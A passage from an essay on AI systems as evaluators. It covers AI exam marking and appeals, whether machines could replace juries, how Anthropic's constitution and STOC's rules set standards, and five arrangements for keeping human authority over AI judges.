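The legal texts support only part of this argument. Neither section 12 nor the OIA's guidance on academic judgment mentions AI, and both are about the matter in dispute rather than who decided it. The mark an essay deserves is a matter for experts whoever marked it, so the OIA probably still couldn't replace a machine's 58 with a 65. But it might find that the university's procedure was unfair because it never got an expert's opinion, and recommend that an academic mark the essay, though the new mark might not be higher.

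The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes a complaint that raised a similar question. An MBA student used an AI detection tool to argue that AI had written part of their dissertation feedback. The university denied it, and the OIA thought it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to the tool. Two markers had also assessed the work, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment. Dickinson points out that markers' accounts will be different once AI is officially part of their work.

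New rules may strengthen Dickinson's case. Dickinson reports in *Students lose procedural rights in the OIA's drive for simplicity* that the OIA's draft scheme describes academic judgment as a decision that only *someone* with the right expertise can make. The consultation has closed, and the final proposals will go to the OIA's board later this year, according to its *Scheme Consultation* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons expects the new scheme to take effect in autumn 2027.

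### What juries do besides reaching a verdict

Sheppard argues that replacing jurors with a machine would be a loss for democracy even if the machine decided negligence cases as accurately as any jury. Jury service lets citizens directly exercise the state's power and makes them give each other reasons. Asking jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done encourages them to look beyond their own preferences, but leaves them to work out the answer. Sheppard compares this effect to experiments in which people were less likely to cheat after trying to recall the Ten Commandments.

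American law leaves jurors a great deal of freedom in applying the reasonable-person test. Their instructions are brief, and state legislatures have mostly avoided adding to the test. Even if a defendant has broken a statute, jurors may be able to excuse the violation because the defendant made a reasonable effort to comply. Sheppard thinks lawmakers who cared only about getting particular outcomes wouldn't leave so much to jurors.

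A machine that only predicted decisions would also pick up influences outside the law, like the marking machine that used the examiner's name. Sheppard cites a study which found that male lawyers at the US Supreme Court were more likely to win if listeners thought they sounded less masculine in a clip of under three seconds.

Juries decide few cases, which is a difficulty for Sheppard's argument. Most negligence claims settle or otherwise end before trial, so automating those would take away little participation. It might even give a ruling to people who can't afford a trial. But lawyers settle claims partly based on what they expect a jury would do, so jurors influence many more cases than they hear. If a machine trained on jury verdicts replaced juries, that influence would come from increasingly outdated verdicts.

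Juries also fall short of the ideal. The legal scholar Jason Solomon, whom Sheppard cites, points to evidence that men and people with high-status jobs tend to dominate deliberations. Research on punitive damages found that jurors took the task seriously but it often seemed too hard for them.

These facts make the loss smaller than the ideal suggests, but they don't remove it, because a machine gives the quieter jurors no part in the decision either. Better jury selection, or a foreperson who made sure everyone spoke, would address unequal participation more directly. But Sheppard doesn't claim that participation outweighs everything else, and a legislator could reasonably accept less of it in return for quicker or more accurate decisions.

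Public participation matters less in exam marking. Exam boards choose examiners for their expertise, not to represent the public, so replacing them would remove expert judgment more than democratic control.

### Who can change each standard?

The power to revise a standard is more widely shared in some practices than in others.

| Standard | Who can change the written standard | Who decides what it means in practice | What outsiders can do |
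|---|---|---|---|
| GCSE mark scheme | The exam board, within Ofqual's rules | Examiners, guided by senior examiners | Ask for a review of a mark |
| Reasonable care in California | The legislature and courts, with the Judicial Council approving the jury instructions | Juries | Vote, serve on a jury, or appeal as a party |
| A chatbot developer's principles | The developer | Its staff, annotators and AI judges | Criticise the principles, give feedback, or use another chatbot |

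In January 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* introduced a document that describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its AI model, Claude, and why. The current version, *Claude's Constitution*, is the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, and Anthropic aims to keep its other guidance and its training consistent with it. The constitution therefore works a little like a rule of recognition, because if an instruction to annotators conflicts with it, Anthropic's staff have a reason to change the instruction.

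The standard Claude follows in practice can still differ from the published text. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. The constitution also doesn't fully fit some of Anthropic's specialised models. Publishing the text helps outsiders notice such differences and criticise the principles, but doesn't let them change the text or the standard Claude follows.

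Anthropic credits people outside the company, and several Claude models, with contributing to the constitution. It also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they want from AI, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Many wanted more time for life outside work, which is useful to know but doesn't help decide whether a chatbot should tell someone an unwelcome truth.

Developers have also asked the public about the principles themselves. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. In 2025, OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people from around the world with its Model Spec and adopted some of the changes participants favoured. Both companies decided what to do with the answers,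 so in Coyne's terms the public supplied evidence but had no authority.

A company is entitled to decide much about its own product, just as a newspaper can choose its own style. That entitlement is a weaker justification when other institutions use the product as a judge. If an exam board marks essays with a general-purpose chatbot, a change to the developer's principles could affect how the chatbot marks a bold or offensive argument, even though the developer has no authority over the exam.

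### A conference rewrites its rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is an example of a community changing its standard openly. STOC selects papers partly for their importance and partly so that researchers can meet and learn from each other. Its *Explaining the New Policies* describes how AI has made it harder to select for both. People can now use AI to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem or being able to answer questions about it, so a good paper is weaker evidence than it used to be that its authors will give a useful talk.

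For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers. Authors must give their names, make their papers public, and record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. After long discussions, the 99-member programme committee voted to adopt the rules, and the steering committee approved them. The organisers call the rules experiments and plan to learn from the results.

The committee partly determines which correct proofs deserve a place at the conference, though not whether a proof is correct. The new rules give the authors' own understanding more weight in that decision. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering the paper's technical merits. That is hard to reconcile with the organisers' statement that they are still mainly evaluating the paper. Two reviewers could read these documents and reasonably treat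 the same paper differently, so the standard isn't entirely clear even though the committee revised it openly.

At STOC, reviewers may use language models to check proofs and look for earlier work, but committee members and reviewers are responsible for every review and decision. STOC also requires all listed authors to be human. AI can therefore help apply the standard without having any authority over it.

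It is too early to tell how well the rules work, because authors won't learn the decisions until 1 February 2027. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without the new rules. The public list has 1,665, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Nobody knows how many papers people would have submitted without the limit, so this count doesn't show that the limit failed.

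Most people who submit papers had no vote on the rules, but they can find out who changed them and why, and can argue for something else before the next conference. For example, *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) proposed another way for the field to adapt its conferences to AI. By contrast, a student whose marks fell after an unannounced software update wouldn't know there was a change to contest.

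### Five ways to keep human authority

If the law allowed an exam board to use a machine as its main marker, the board could still keep some authority for people in several ways.

Appeals to a person protect students from bad marks only if the students use them. Dickinson reports research in which only 8% of university students had heard of the OIA, and 36% said their biggest barrier to complaining was doubt that it would make a difference.

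Appeals also leave the machine more authority than one might expect. If 13, 14 and 15 are all defensible marks for an essay and the machine gives 13, a reviewer following Ofqual's present approach would let the 13 stand because it isn't an error. The machine's mark would therefore decide every case in which qualified people could reasonably disagree, which are the cases where the standard depends most on the evaluators. Having the reviewer mark the essay afresh would avoid this but bring back the unfairness that Ofqual's approach is meant to prevent.

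*Blind human marking of a random sample* protects the power of revision, because it shows the board what examiners think when they haven't seen the machine's marks. If the gap between an examiner's mark and the machine's has a standard deviation of two marks, 400 essays are enough to estimate the average gap with a standard error of

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.1 \text{ marks},$$

provided that enough different examiners take part. The cost is small for a large exam. But a random sample is bad at finding rare essays. If one essay in 1,000 takes an approach that the examiners have never seen, there is only about a 33% chance that a sample of 400 will include one. The board also has to decide in advance what it will do about a large gap, or it may know that its examiners disagree with the machine and carry on using the machine anyway.

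*Reserving novel cases* for people lets them decide what the standard requires where past marks give the least guidance. Someone or something has to find those cases first, and the machine's own confidence may not identify them reliably, as Williamson warns. Even a good detector would create a lot of work. Suppose 1% of 100,000 essays are novel, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Examiners would have to read 5,850 essays to find 900 novel ones, and the machine would still mark the other 100. Examiners who saw only unusual essays might also lose their sense of what an ordinary one looks like. Like overrides for exceptional cases, this arrangement can't correct a standard that has gone wrong for common essays.

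*Published reasons* make a decision easier to criticise. Authority doesn't depend on them, since American juries usually give none, although Sheppard notes that some European courts explain decisions in which lay people take part. Because an AI judge's own explanations can be unreliable, the senior examiners could publish their reasons for approving the machine, along with examples of disputed essays and the marks they think each should get. That would take their time, and students might learn to imitate the examples. Audit trails, which the e-Assessment Association recommends, help people find out what happened to a script, but even a complete record doesn't justify a bad mark.

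*A fixed expiry date* means that the machine loses its authority unless senior examiners renew it. Although every exam has a new mark scheme, a machine may interpret phrases like "well-supported" the same way from one year to the next, and an expiry date makes someone review that interpretation. The machine must be tested regularly, however, and a replacement might mark differently, which would be unfair to students in neighbouring years. Renewal can also become a formality, especially if the board judges the machine by marks that the machine has influenced.

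Students need appeals whatever else the board does. Blind marking combined with an expiry date is probably the best way to protect the power to revise the standard. The blind marks show whether the examiners' standard has moved away from the machine's, and the expiry date forces the senior examiners to act on what they find.

### Could AI join the evaluators?

So far, people have been the evaluators, and the AI judge has only tried to match or assist them. A community could instead accept an AI system as a member whose judgments help determine the standard. Hindriks's account of acceptance doesn't rule this out. If a group can give a referee the power to decide the score, it could presumably give an AI system some of the power to decide what counts as a good essay.

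Communities have admitted new members before, often for good reasons. In 1975, the US Supreme Court struck down Louisiana's rule that women could be included in jury pools only if they had volunteered in writing. Sheppard quotes the court's view that broad participation is critical to public confidence in criminal justice. An AI system might also detect things people miss. For example, it could compare an essay with thousands of others and show that examiners had penalised an argument in some essays and rewarded it in others.

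In some practices, AI systems may become part of the audience. Maintainers want readable code partly because someone will have to change it later. If AI systems make most of those changes, whether the code is readable enough seems to depend partly on whether they can follow it.

The comparison with jurors is limited because Louisiana's women already belonged to the community and lived under its laws, whereas an AI judge doesn't get injured in a shop or need an exam grade to get into university. This difference matters a lot in negligence law, where part of the point is to have the people who live under a standard help apply it. It may matter less in a specialist field, where people value a colleague mainly for seeing what is good or bad in a piece of work.

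It is also hard to decide how to count an AI system. Suppose 1,600 examiners work in 400 panels of four, and the board adds the same machine to every panel as a fifth marker. If the machine gives unusual essays two marks fewer than the others do, and each panel uses the average, every unusual essay in the country loses 0.4 marks. A harsh examiner would affect only her own panel. The machine has one vote on each panel but 400 in the community as a whole, and the company that updates it could change all of them at once.

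An AI system can contribute arguments to a judgment without having the authority to decide it. Woodruff's *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* describes an experiment that offered authors AI feedback on their papers. If a system finds a gap in a proof, the author can check whether the gap is there, regardless of who found it. Examiners can consider an AI system's argument about an essay in the same way, and learn from it while remaining responsible for the standard.

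The Claude models that contributed to Anthropic's constitution seem to have had this kind of role, since the company kept the final decision. Their agreement would be weak evidence that the principles are good, because Anthropic had trained them on its earlier ideas about how Claude should behave. An objection from them could be more informative if people checked it and found it convincing.

Giving an AI system a vote would change who the evaluators are, so the decision belongs to whoever has the power to change the standard. In England, Ofqual could consult students and examiners, amend its definition of an assessor, and reverse the change if it went badly. But if examiners get used to accepting the AI system's marks, it will have as much influence as if it had a vote, even though no one decided to give it one and Ofqual's rules still require a human assessor.
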